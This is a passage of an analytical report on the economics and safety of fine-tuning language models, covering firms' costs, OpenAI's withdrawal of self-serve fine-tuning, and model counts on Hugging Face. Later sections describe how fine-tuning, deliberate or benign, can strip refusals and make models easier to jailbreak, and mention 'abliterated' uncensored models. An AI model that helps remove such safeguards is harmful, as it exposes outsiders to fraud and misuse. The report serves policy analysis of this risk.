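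Travelers, a large American insurer, most closely resembles the hypothetical one. Travelers (2026) says it trained TravelersLLM on millions of company documents, and that the model consistently beat commercial ones on tens of thousands of insurance questions. These are the company's own tests, and the announcement doesn't give scores or name the base model. The research firm Forrester lists TravelersLLM among models that companies have built from open weights. Mojgan Lefebvre, the insurer's technology chief, told CIO Dive that Travelers has kept its frontier models and that its applications use either those or TravelersLLM, depending on the task.

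AT&T uses nearly every method. It fine-tuned Google's Gemma 4 to make its OTel models, which specialize in telecommunications. It also fine-tunes models with 4 to 7 billion weights for narrow jobs. Koetsier quotes Markus in *AT&T Says SLMs Run At 10% Of The Cost Of LLMs* as saying that these often cost about a tenth as much as large models and are about as accurate. AT&T plans to move applications more than a year old, which account for about 25% of its tokens, to open models. An AT&T executive told Fierce Network that open models should by now be good enough for these applications, perhaps with only small changes to the prompt. The company also found seven applications that didn't need generative AI.

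Using an open-weight model is poor evidence that a firm has fine-tuned one, because the firm may only be trying to cut costs. The dating app Tinder's AI spending rose from an annual rate of about $1 million in January 2026 to $10 million in July, and it began sending some queries to open-weight models, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report. The account mentions no fine-tuning at Tinder. Uber reduced its cost per AI request by 34%, partly by using open-weight models through outside hosts, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports.

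### Reasons other than price

Speed is one reason to fine-tune. Travelers says TravelersLLM completes insurance tasks more than twice as fast as leading frontier models, which matters to an adjuster with a customer on the phone. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) fine-tuned models with fewer than a billion weights to extract relationships from text. These models can run offline on an ordinary computer.

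Firms also want to keep control of their data. 机器之心 reports that Digital Realty, which operates data centres, runs an internal chat system on open-weight models so that customer data never reaches an outside frontier model. Keeping the data in-house didn't require fine-tuning. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* warns that even when a model runs locally, logs, poorly secured disks and automatic usage reports can expose what people type.

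Some firms worry about depending on a provider that may become a competitor. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, Kulp (2026) interviews an executive at SmartBear, a software company, who gives this as a reason for testing open-weight models. Constantin describes two precedents, in which Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a coding tool, while developing its own Claude Code, and OpenAI moved to end its contract with Cursor, another coding tool, after SpaceX bought the company. Thomson Reuters similarly says in *Why we built Thomson* that it wants to improve its own model instead of relying on whatever a third party builds next.

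Fine-tuning reduces this dependence only if the firm can take the result elsewhere, which it can't do with an adapter for a closed model. A firm with its own model may still need a frontier one. Constantin reports that Anthropic showed investors a slide about startups building their own models, with a reminder that Harvey still needs Claude Opus for its hardest work.

The most ambitious motive is to turn private data into an advantage that rivals can't copy. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a major legal database, and says it has so far trained Thomson on less than 10% of its content. Travelers has its own documents and decades of experience with claims. Harvey, by contrast, used no customer data to train Tenet, relying instead on public data, synthetic data and material from hired experts, all of which a well-funded rival could also obtain.

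Such an advantage may not last. Harvey worked with OpenAI on a custom-trained model for case law (OpenAI, *Harvey*). By May 2025, Harvey (2025) reported that seven newer general models, once fitted into its product, outperformed the system it had first benchmarked less than a year earlier. A firm that fine-tunes to gain a lead over general models will probably have to pay F repeatedly to keep it.

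### Fine-tuning without need

In *When to Fine-Tune — and When Not To*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for his AI courses, guesses that perhaps 75% of the teams he sees fine-tuning could get good results from simpler techniques, such as longer prompts or having a model work through a task in several steps. For the other 25%, he knows of no better way than fine-tuning to reach their goal. His examples include raising a customer-service bot's rate of correct actions from 95% to 99%, and imitating a person's writing style. He also still meets teams that fine-tune a model to teach it facts when retrieval would work better.

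This is one expert's impression and not a survey, but the break-even figures fit it well. Few firms send millions of requests to a single application, and the rest need a sizeable gain in accuracy to justify the expense of fine-tuning. As models improve, prompting works for more tasks, but firms also get better small models to train. Forrester argues that stronger open-weight models and better tools are making fine-tuning practical for many more uses. A chief executive at Ramp, which sells expense-management software, said in Constantin's report that training a model was starting to make sense for the company, though it had not a year earlier.

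A firm can also have reasons to fine-tune that a cost comparison misses. Fierce Network reports that AT&T made its OTel models partly to gain experience training on large groups of GPUs. That could be a sensible investment even if the models never earn back their cost. But outsiders can't easily put a value on experience, which makes it harder to test the premise that firms fine-tune when their gains exceed their costs.

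### The harm that F and s leave out

These calculations count only the firm's own costs and savings. If fine-tuning makes the model more likely to help a stranger write a fraudulent email, the victim's loss appears in neither F nor s. Suppose the added harm to outsiders averages a tenth of a cent per request. In the Inkling example, the saving net of this harm falls from $0.0067 to $0.0057 per request, and fine-tuning is a net benefit to the firm and outsiders combined only after about 8.7 million requests. A firm that expects 8 million will still fine-tune, like the smaller insurer in the earlier example. Paying for testing and repair would raise F without raising s.

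## Why some providers sell fine-tuning and OpenAI is ending it

A firm can fine-tune a closed model only if the provider sells the service, because nobody else has the weights. In August 2023, OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune its GPT-3.5 model by uploading examples and starting a training job, without negotiating a contract. By April 2024, OpenAI reported that thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models this way. It now accepts training jobs only from recent users, and it will accept none after January 6, 2027. Microsoft launched a new fine-tuning service in June 2026, less than four weeks after OpenAI announced its withdrawal.

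### What a seller earns and what it gives up

Training fees are the smallest part of the business. The insurer's first-year budget includes $132 for training compute and $14,500 for hosting, about 110 times as much. When OpenAI launched fine-tuning for GPT-4o in 2024, it gave every organization a million free training tokens a day for an introductory period. Thirty days of that allowance would have covered the insurer's training run. A company that gives training away presumably expects to earn money when customers use the fine-tuned model.

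Fine-tuning also makes it more expensive for customers to leave. An adapter for a closed model doesn't work on any other model, so customers have to train and test again even when they move to the same provider's next model. Microsoft extended its support for fine-tuned GPT-4o models because some customers didn't have time to retrain and evaluate before the base model was retired. In the insurer's budget, one such retraining cost $5,400, nearly all of it for staff, so a rival has to save the insurer at least that much to give it a reason to leave.

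But a fine-tuned model can earn the seller less per request. When the insurer in the earlier example replaced Inkling and a long prompt with a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and a short one, its payment per request fell by about 96%. Thinking Machines sells both models, so it would lose most of that income. It may still earn more overall if the customer would otherwise have gone elsewhere, or if the lower price leads to many more requests. A provider that earns most of its money from its largest model has less to gain from selling fine-tuning.

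Old models also add to providers' costs. Sharing one base model among many adapters saves money only while that base model gets plenty of traffic. Suppose a server costs $50 an hour and can handle 100,000 requests in that time. At full load, each request costs the provider $0.0005. If ordinary customers then move to a newer model, and the remaining fine-tuned versions receive only 2,000 requests an hour, each request costs $0.025, or 50 times as much. The provider can absorb the loss, charge by the hour, or shut the model down.

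Training jobs also compete for the processors that answer customers' requests. According to OpenAI's *Increased latency on fine-tuning jobs* (2025), high load slowed training one Friday in September, and the company needed almost 22 hours to clear the problem after identifying it, even with extra capacity. Microsoft charges less to train on idle hardware, where it may interrupt a job and resume it later.

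Customers can also misuse fine-tuning by uploading data meant to remove a model's refusals, and even harmless data can weaken them by accident. When OpenAI extended fine-tuning to its o4-mini model in May 2025, VentureBeat cautioned that fine-tuned models may be easier to jailbreak, meaning to prompt into answering requests they would normally refuse. Checking for this costs money. When a customer pauses a training job on an OpenAI model, for example, Microsoft runs safety evaluations before it releases a version the customer can deploy. A provider also risks its reputation, since a newspaper reporting a crime committed with a fine-tuned GPT model will probably name OpenAI and not the customer that fine-tuned it.

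### How OpenAI is withdrawing

OpenAI changed course within about a year. In May 2025 it was still adding models and training methods to the service. Its guide for businesses that year made fine-tuning one of seven lessons for adopting AI and compared it to having a suit tailored, as Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, recalls. OpenAI now gives this timetable:

| Date | What ends |
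|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Training by organizations that had never fine-tuned before |
| July 2, 2026 | Training by organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| January 6, 2027 | All new self-serve training |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the smaller "mini" version of each, along with every fine-tuned version of them |

OpenAI promised to keep fine-tuned models running until it retired their base models. A firm that trains a GPT-4.1 model on the last permitted day will lose it eight days later. The extra months of access are therefore worth little to anyone whose model needs a year to pay for itself.

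Customers also got less notice than they might have expected. OpenAI announced the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shutdowns on October 14, exactly three months ahead. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant predicted six months' notice for GPT-4.1. Under its current policy, OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three months for specialized variants, unless safety or compliance requires a faster shutdown.

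OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models. Customers can't fine-tune it through the self-serve service, because OpenAI is adding no new models to that service while winding it down. Some may be able to keep an old model by paying for dedicated capacity, which they have to arrange with OpenAI's sales team. OpenAI's announcement covers only self-serve training, so it doesn't rule out individually negotiated projects like the case-law model it built with Harvey.

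### OpenAI's reason and other people's guesses

OpenAI told customers by email that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, and that prompting is now cheaper and faster. As a result, the company wrote, it was seeing "fewer use cases that require fine-tuning," according to Sawers. OpenAI thus partly attributes its decision to low demand, though it has published no supporting figures.

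The explanation is plausible. It fits Ng's guess that most teams he sees fine-tuning don't need to, and the break-even volumes in the previous section, which few firms reach. But by then customers had few models worth fine-tuning. The forum thread lists only GPT-4.1 variants for training on worked examples and o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. In May 2026, a firm was choosing between a year-old model it could train and a much newer one it could only prompt. Many would have picked the newer one even if they wanted to fine-tune it, so weak demand for the service doesn't show that customers had stopped wanting fine-tuning.

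Microsoft reported the opposite trend in December 2025, with growing demand for fine-tuning from businesses that wanted their AI agents to respond quickly, cost less and call the right tools. It cited Docusign, which had used fine-tuned models to cut its cost per document by more than half. Neither company is neutral, since Microsoft was advertising a product and OpenAI was explaining why it had dropped one.

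Both could still be right if a few heavy users were training more while everyone else lost interest. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, describes such a split in Sawers's report. Voss says a small elite, including the coding companies Cursor and Cognition, trains models more than ever, while most engineers now improve the prompts, tools and tests around a model. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, offers some indirect support. Hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of those two models on Microsoft's cloud. That averages at least two billion tokens per customer, so at least some of them were very heavy users.

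Other explanations are conjecture. One participant in the forum thread guessed that OpenAI had given up on fine-tuning until its planned Stargate data centres provided spare processors. Another developer, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, wondered whether the company was saving money. The September 2025 slowdown shows that fine-tuning used scarce hardware, but not that OpenAI is ending it for that reason.

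OpenAI may also have wanted to maintain fewer models. In a separate email reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, it said it was retiring a group of older models to improve reliability and simplify customers' choices. Fine-tuned models are a reason to keep their old base models running, so a company that wants to retire old models would have a reason not to sell more fine-tuning. But that email was about base models, so the link to fine-tuning is an inference.

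Safety is the possible reason with the least evidence for OpenAI's decision. Ending fine-tuning does remove a provider's exposure to its misuse, but the reasons Sawers quotes from OpenAI's email concern performance, cost and demand.

*The Cost of Overfitting the Harness (2026)*, a short commentary, questions the claim that better models make fine-tuning unnecessary. It argues that the large labs are concentrating on a few uses and training their models to work with the labs' own harnesses, the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions. If so, a newer model could be a worse fit for a firm with an unusual task, and that firm would need fine-tuning more than before. The commentary's example, one programmer's struggle to get models to work properly in an open-source harness called Pi, is too little evidence to show a general decline.

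### Sellers that gain when others customize

Unlike OpenAI, Thinking Machines sells training on other developers' open-weight models, so a better release from Qwen or Moonshot gives it a better product to sell. It also publishes the weights of its own model, Inkling. That lets other companies compete to host it, but every firm that decides to adapt Inkling is a possible customer for the training service.

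Nvidia sells the chips used to train and run models, and in September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site where developers share open-weight models. If a firm leaves OpenAI and runs an adapted open-weight model on its own servers, OpenAI loses the revenue, but the firm still has to buy or rent GPUs. Nvidia also supplies the large labs, so it doesn't need closed models to fail, but it has reason to want thousands of other organizations to train and run models too. Hugging Face helps with that by making open weights easy to find.

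Cloud companies also earn money from the hardware used for fine-tuning, whoever made the model. MSDynamicsWorld reported in December 2025 that customers could fine-tune Mistral Large 3, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, on Microsoft's cloud and then export the weights to run elsewhere. Allowing export makes it easier for these customers to leave Microsoft, but they could have trained the same open model with a competitor anyway.

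Microsoft places more restrictions on its own models. At its Build conference in June, Microsoft (2026) introduced Frontier Tuning, which adapts the company's MAI models through reinforcement learning in a simulated version of the customer's work. It told developers that the resulting models would "become your moat", an advantage that competitors can't copy. In November it announced MAI Licensed Weights. Maldonado (2026), in *MAI Licensed Weights, los modelos de Microsoft en tu Azure*, explains that a customer can run its adapted model in its own Azure account, but the weights remain unpublished. Dobler (2026) reports in *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen* that the licence allows the model to run only in Azure. A customer that leaves Azure therefore can't take its model with it. The restriction may not apply to all of Microsoft's models, since the company said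 in June that developers could also tune MAI weights through two outside hosts, Fireworks and Baseten.

Microsoft markets fine-tuning largely as a way to pay OpenAI less. Its *Don’t rent a generic model. Tune your own* reports results from several customers and compares most of those results with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. AT&T's version of MAI Code 2 Flash beats GPT-6.1 Sol at standard 5G network analysis for a fiftieth of the cost. Optimizely, which sells software for testing websites, raised a Microsoft model's score on a coding benchmark from 66.1 to 83.6.

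Optimizely's result is the most informative, because it compares a model before and after tuning. AT&T's saving includes whatever it gained by switching to a smaller model. Woven by Toyota, which develops driving software, reports that its tuned model produced acceptable code fixes in 44% of the cases where frontier models' fixes had needed human rework. That sample contains only the frontier models' failures, so it doesn't show how often the tuned model would fail where they succeeded. Microsoft said in June that its tuned model for Excel was up to ten times as efficient as GPT-5.4, but according to a footnote, this was a projection from list prices.

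A newcomer to frontier models can afford to let customers run small tuned models cheaply because much of the business this displaces belonged to other companies, whereas OpenAI would mostly displace its own sales. No one has shown that this difference influenced OpenAI's decision to end fine-tuning, but it would give the two companies different incentives even if their costs were identical.

### What firms can still fine-tune

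OpenAI's withdrawal doesn't end fine-tuning of closed models, though the choice is narrower than a list of sellers suggests.

| Seller | Base models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Recent users only, until January 6, 2027 |
| Microsoft | OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini families, with GPT-5 in private preview | Listed in May 2026, but several have since reached their planned retirement dates |
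| Microsoft | Open-weight models: Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-20B | In public preview in May 2026 |
| Microsoft | Its own MAI models, including Code 2 Flash | On offer in December 2026 |
| Amazon | Llama 2, plus imported models that customers trained elsewhere | Priced in August 2026 |
| Google | Gemini | On sale through Google Cloud |
| Anthropic | Claude, through Amazon Bedrock | Reported in May 2026 |
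| Thinking Machines | Open-weight models, including Qwen, Kimi, GPT-OSS and Inkling | Priced in November 2026 |

The Anthropic entry rests on a single sentence by Sawers, who doesn't specify which Claude models customers could train.

Microsoft's range of OpenAI models has probably shrunk since May. In a June schedule, Microsoft said the GPT-4.1 family would retire on October 14, and training on those models was to end at the same time. Existing fine-tuned models last longer on Azure than at OpenAI. Microsoft plans to run customized versions of GPT-4o until March 31, 2027, eleven weeks after OpenAI switches off its own. Customized versions of GPT-4.1 get a year after training ends, or until October 2027 if the schedule held. A firm that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 through Microsoft would then have about nine more months to find a replacement than one that used OpenAI.

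### Where OpenAI's customers go

Customers who can no longer fine-tune at OpenAI have three main options. They can go back to prompting or retrieval on a newer model, move to another company that fine-tunes closed models, or adapt an open-weight model.

No one has published a count of how many take each route. OpenAI could produce one for the customers who stayed, since it knows which organizations had fine-tuned models and what they use now, but tracing those who left would be harder. Most of the public evidence is opinion. Voss thinks the average engineer has moved on to prompts and tools. Rinat Abdullin, who founded an AI consultancy, wrote on LinkedIn that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with careful prompting and quality control. Both were describing the whole industry rather than OpenAI's former customers.

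In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one customer who uses a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters says that prompting and retrieval can't keep a personality consistent. Another complains that general models are never accurate enough for every profession. These complaints show that some customers can't simply go back to prompting, but not how many, because people whose models are easy to replace have less reason to post. Rising use of open-weight models doesn't settle the question either, because lower prices and better models would have attracted firms anyway.

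The effect on safety depends on these shares. Ignore the firms that move to another closed provider, and let q be the fraction of the rest that moves to open weights. Let the average customer's expected harm to outsiders be P when it prompts an unmodified model, C when it uses a fine-tuned model on the provider's service, and O when it uses a fine-tuned open-weight model. Before the withdrawal, each customer caused C. Afterwards the average is (1 − q)P + qO. Assuming that O is the largest of the three and P the smallest, the withdrawal reduces harm only if

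q < (C − P) / (O − P).

With invented values of $1,000 for P, $3,000 for C and $9,000 for O, total harm rises if more than 25% of customers move to open weights, even if most customers end up using a model with its refusals intact. If O is only $4,000, that threshold is 67%, and the withdrawal probably reduces total harm.

The gap between O and C depends on what the provider was doing for safety. OpenAI could screen training data, filter answers and close abusive accounts. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own servers loses these protections. For the insurer, data screening may matter little because its claims records contain nothing toxic, but the loss of filters and monitoring matters more, at least if the public can use the model. A host that trains or runs open-weight models could provide similar checks, but a customer who dislikes them can move the adapter to another host.

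The customers who switch to open weights are also unlikely to be typical, because those who most need fine-tuning have the most reason to switch, and firms with engineers can do so most easily. O could be close to C if these customers mainly use their models internally, but much higher if many of them run character chatbots that anyone can talk to.

People who want a model without refusals can already download one, so OpenAI's withdrawal has little effect on where they go. It does prevent them from training OpenAI's closed models to misbehave, but GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and firms can now adapt much stronger open-weight models. OpenAI has also released the weights of its GPT-OSS models. Former customers can fine-tune these on Tinker, on Microsoft's cloud, or on their own hardware, where OpenAI can't see the training data or the results.

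## How many firms fine-tune and how many models result

Surveys suggest that most organizations building with AI don't fine-tune, yet the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models, many of them adapted from others. Both can be true because the surveys count organizations or products, while the site counts uploads. The argument about harm depends on how many fine-tuned models firms have put into use and how many people have access to them, but nobody has those figures.

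### What practitioners report

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that 70% of the AI agents studied ran on unmodified models. (An agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in several steps, often using other software.) The figure comes from 20 interview case studies, 14 of which involved no fine-tuning, and not from the project's survey of 306 practitioners. Even if those 20 cases had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly lie between 48% and 85%. The sample was not random, because the researchers started with large technology companies in their own professional network and widened the search from there. Most of the teams were in the Americas.

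Two of the interviewed teams said they didn't fine-tune because existing models already met their needs. Teams also cited the work involved and the cost of retraining whenever they changed base models. The saving per request in the break-even calculation mattered little to them, because the cost of running a frontier model was negligible next to the pay of the doctors or senior engineers who would otherwise do the work. Changing models also caused problems for teams that used prompting, and some kept old models running because newer ones broke the prompts and tests they had written.

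Of the six remaining cases, five involved fine-tuning on worked examples and one used a model trained by reinforcement learning for scientific discovery. Only two of those five teams fine-tuned routinely. The other three did so for particular business clients, when the client had suitable data and the cost was justified.

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* reports a larger minority fine-tuning. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, received 1,340 responses in November and December 2025. It found that 57% of the organizations weren't fine-tuning, so up to 43% were, though the published figure doesn't separate models in daily use from one-off experiments. Anyone could answer the survey, and 63% of respondents worked in technology and 49% at companies with fewer than 100 people, so the result is a poor guide to the typical insurer or manufacturer.

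The European insurance authority's 2026 survey is the most recent of the three and has the lowest figure, with 21% of respondents fine-tuning models. It covers only one industry, but its respondents are ordinary insurers rather than people who follow AI agents closely enough to answer a survey about them.

Some of the spread probably comes from differences in what the surveys counted. Pan and colleagues examined one system per team, whereas LangChain's survey could count an organization as fine-tuning if it had trained a single model for one of many products. Both surveys covered agents, whose varied tasks tend to suit prompting better than the narrow, repetitive jobs where fine-tuning is most worthwhile. Both may therefore understate how common fine-tuning is across all uses of AI. The three surveys can't establish a trend because their questions and respondents differed. *The Economics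 of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) repeats a forecast that 90% of companies will have deployed at least one fine-tuned language model by 2030. If the survey figures are roughly right, that would require much faster growth than anyone has yet documented.

### What the model counts include

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. By late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960.

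Many of these models do not refuse requests in the first place, so fine-tuning cannot remove that safeguard. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data is a classifier that detects explicit images. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese account of Hugging Face's summer report, models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of downloads among models of known size. Qwen3-8B, the small model in the insurer's example, has about eight billion.

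A better starting point is the number of derivatives, meaning models made from other models. This number includes fine-tunes, but also merged models and quantized copies, which store each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Laufer and colleagues count 18 direct descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1, of which five were fine-tunes and 13 were quantized copies.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 well-known language models and counts a derivative only if its page names one of these as its base, it has more than five downloads, and it isn't a copy repackaged to run on personal computers. By this count, Alibaba's Qwen family was the base for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. These rules don't filter out all the clutter, and the report attributes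 an odd spike in June 2024 mostly to spam. The percentages also show only which models people prefer to adapt, not how many firms are adapting them.

Totals depend heavily on what counts as a derivative. Hugging Face (2026) put the number of Qwen derivatives at more than 113,000 in March, or over 200,000 if it included every model tagged with the name. In August, Constellation Research quoted a Hugging Face figure of 151,448, and Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba claimed more than 300,000. In November, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), on Hugging Face's fall report, gave more than 170,000. This is lower than Alibaba's August figure because the companies were counting different things.

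Most models on the site get very little use, though estimates of the share differ. theCUBE Research reports that 85.6% have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and that 1.5% of repositories receive 99.2% of all downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that 851,000 models, or 45% of the site at the time, had at least 200 downloads, which leaves 55% below that level. theCUBE's figure implies that only about 426,000 models had reached 200 downloads a year later. Lifetime downloads can't fall, so the two counts must use different methods unless many of the models above 200 downloads were removed from the site.

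Adapters account for a small but growing share of downloads. Longpre and colleagues had people classify the 2,875 models that ranked among the top 200 in at least one week between June 2020 and August 2025. Models made with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA, received 0.7% of downloads up to 2022, 6.1% in 2023, 6.5% in 2024 and 8.8% in 2025. The sample covers 49.6% of all downloads but leaves out the long tail, where most adapters presumably are. Hugging Face attributes the same 49.6% to 200 models, which looks like a misreading. The study gives no separate figure for full fine-tuning by customizing firms. Instruction tuning accounted for 6.5% of downloads in 2025, but providers commonly do that themselves before release.

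### Using open weights without changing them

Firms have started using open-weight models much more in the past year. On Vercel's gateway, which passes developers' requests to the models they choose, the open-weight share of tokens rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026 (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*). Both agent surveys finished before most of that rise, and 17 of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues studied were using closed models. A survey repeated today might find more fine-tuning, since more firms now have weights they could train.

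It might also find very little change. Requests through a gateway presumably go mostly to a host's standard copy of a model, and a few heavy users can shift the share of tokens without many firms switching. In Lambert and Brand's data, use and adaptation diverged widely. DeepSeek's models handled 75.6% of the open-model tokens they recorded in June 2025 on OpenRouter, a similar service, but developers mostly used a few DeepSeek models without modifying them, and Qwen remained the usual choice for fine-tuning.

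### How a minority of firms can produce so many models

Part of the volume comes from hobbyists rather than firms customizing models for their work. In Longpre and colleagues' sample, models uploaded by people with no listed organization received 39% of downloads in 2025, compared with 37% for models from companies. Many of these people make adapters that add an artistic style or a character to an image generator. Others deliberately remove refusals. At least three of the models trending on Hugging Face in late October had "uncensored" or "abliterated" (stripped of refusals) in their names, and two of those had more than 1.7 million downloads each.

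Firms that do fine-tune each train many models. The insurer's first-year budget includes ten training runs, which would produce ten adapters for one assistant. This appears to be normal, since OpenAI's 2024 figures for its fine-tuning service work out to 20 or more models per organization. Most of those models were presumably experiments that the customer never released.

Those OpenAI models don't appear on Hugging Face, and neither do most of the models relevant to how many firms fine-tune. An insurer, for example, has no reason to publish an adapter trained on its claims files. Over 30% of the Fortune 500 have verified Hugging Face accounts, but an account doesn't show whether a company has trained anything, and a company can fine-tune a downloaded model without uploading the result. Download counts can also understate use, as Lambert and Brand point out, because a large deployment can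 register as a single download if the firm copies the model once and runs it on its own machines.

So public counts include many irrelevant models and miss many relevant ones, and there's no good way to estimate the net error. The survey results are consistent with a very large number of models. Suppose, hypothetically, that a million firms use generative AI, 20% of them fine-tune, and each of those trains ten models. That makes 2 million models, even though four out of five firms never trained one. If each fine-tuning firm keeps one model in service, only 200,000 are in use. Only a tenth of the models trained would then matter for harm, and the share could be even smaller if most of the 200,000 serve only employees.

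### What disappears from one model to the next

A firm that builds on someone else's fine-tuned model needs to know what they changed. On Hugging Face, developers should record this in the model card, a page describing how they trained the model, what it is for and what risks it has. Laufer and colleagues found that a third of all models have no card. Most of these have no recorded parent or derivative, while models with a recorded parent or derivative almost always have a card, though it may be only a few characters long.

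On average, a parent model's card is about twice as long as its derivative's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives have a card containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", which suggests that the training software wrote at least part of it. A short card can refer readers to the parent's card for anything that hasn't changed, but the parent's card can't cover any change that fine-tuning made to how the model handles dangerous requests. Laufer and colleagues didn't measure whether developers reported safety tests, so the loss of safety information is an inference from their data on card length and wording. Any loss could build up over generations, and some lineages on the site run to nearly 40.

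Some derivatives also have a different licence from their parent. Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 cases in which a derivative could have kept its parent's licence, and in about 48,000 of them (15%) it had not. The changes are mostly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids certain uses and requires developers to pass its terms on to the next user. When a derivative of a Gemma model changes licence, the new one is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such rules. A firm that finds one of these models may never learn that the original had restrictions, whether or not they are legally enforceable.

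Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement. Carelessness or a default setting in an upload tool could produce a similar pattern. Other developers don't state a licence. In Longpre and colleagues' sample, models with no documented licence received 17% of downloads up to 2022 and 31% in 2025.

These results cover only models whose developers recorded the parent model. Developers who don't name the parent are probably also less careful with the model card and licence, so the true losses may be larger.

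### Whether cheaper adapters mean more models

If cheap adapters drive the number of fine-tuned models, that number should rise after training gets cheaper. Longpre and colleagues give some support to this idea, crediting LoRA-based workflows with greatly lowering the barrier to participation.

The timing only loosely fits the idea that cheaper methods led to more fine-tuning. LoRA dates from 2021, but parameter-efficient models had only 0.7% of downloads up to 2022. Their share rose to 6.1% in 2023, after the release of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator that thousands of people wanted to adapt. A cheap method seems to have had little effect until there was a popular model to use it on. QLoRA made fine-tuning language models even cheaper in 2023, but the share rose only to 6.5% the next year. This is weak evidence against the idea, because total downloads were growing quickly,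 and a flat share of a growing total can still be a large increase in numbers. Many of these adapters were also for image models, which QLoRA was not designed for.

The 2026 data don't settle the question. According to Hugging Face's summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, people added a steady 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day over the first seven months of the year. The whole site grew by about 76,000 models a month over that period, from 2.43 million to 2.96 million, and by roughly 80,000 a month from then until late October. Tinker's small price rise in July was unlikely to show up in figures this rough, particularly since most developers can train elsewhere or on their own hardware.

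Better base models are the most obvious rival explanation. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a standard index, at 60% of the price. As the gap narrows, more people have a reason to adapt open models even if training costs stay the same. The shift from Llama to Qwen also suggests that the base model matters. Training an adapter should cost about the same for Llama and Qwen models of the same size, so cheaper training can't explain why developers switched. Lambert and Brand trace the shift to the release of Qwen 2.5 in September 2024. Laufer and colleagues find that the largest model families grow slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. This S-curve looks more like the spread of a popular product than a response to falling prices.

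Easier tools also confound the comparison. The automatically written cards suggest that software now handles much of the work of publishing a model. If a training program uploads its results by default, the site will gain models even if people train no more of them than before.

Economists would summarize the effect of price on fine-tuning as a price elasticity, the percentage change in the amount of fine-tuning divided by the percentage change in its price. No one seems to have published an estimate. Making one would require the prices firms actually paid, a count that includes private models, and a price change that didn't coincide with a better model. OpenAI may have suitable data. When its free training allowance for GPT-4o ended, the price rose while the model stayed roughly the same, so comparing the number of training jobs before and after would help estimate the elasticity.

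*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* separates a closed-model provider's computing costs from the fee customers pay. Cheaper computing helps customers only if the provider lowers that fee.

Suppose that halving the total cost of fine-tuning would quadruple the amount people do, which is a generous assumption. If the price of training compute halved, the insurer's total cost would fall by less than 0.2%, and firms like it would do about 0.3% more fine-tuning. A hobbyist who has free data, works unpaid and runs the adapter on a home computer pays for little except training. The same price cut would halve the hobbyist's total cost and quadruple the amount of fine-tuning. Cheap adapters could therefore account for much of the growth on Hugging Face while hardly affecting how many large firms fine-tune.

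Very small companies fall in between. A two-person startup that trains on its own chat logs, pays nobody to label them and skips formal evaluation has costs much like the hobbyist's. Cheaper training could easily lead it to release an untested model.

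## What ordinary fine-tuning does to safeguards

After fine-tuning on harmless data, a model may answer a third or more of the dangerous requests it used to refuse, or it may refuse as reliably as before, depending largely on the data. General instruction data usually weaken refusals, while narrow task data, which are more like an insurer's claims, mostly don't. Researchers disagree about how much fine-tuning weakens refusals, partly because they measure it in different ways.

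### The first experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their benign data included Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Both models gave more harmful answers after training on the benign data. Fine-tuning intended to remove the safeguards weakened them more, and was already cheap.

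Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might have forgotten its safety training, or that training it to be helpful might have worked against its training to be harmless. They didn't test either explanation, and later experiments are evidence against simple forgetting.

### Which training data weaken refusals

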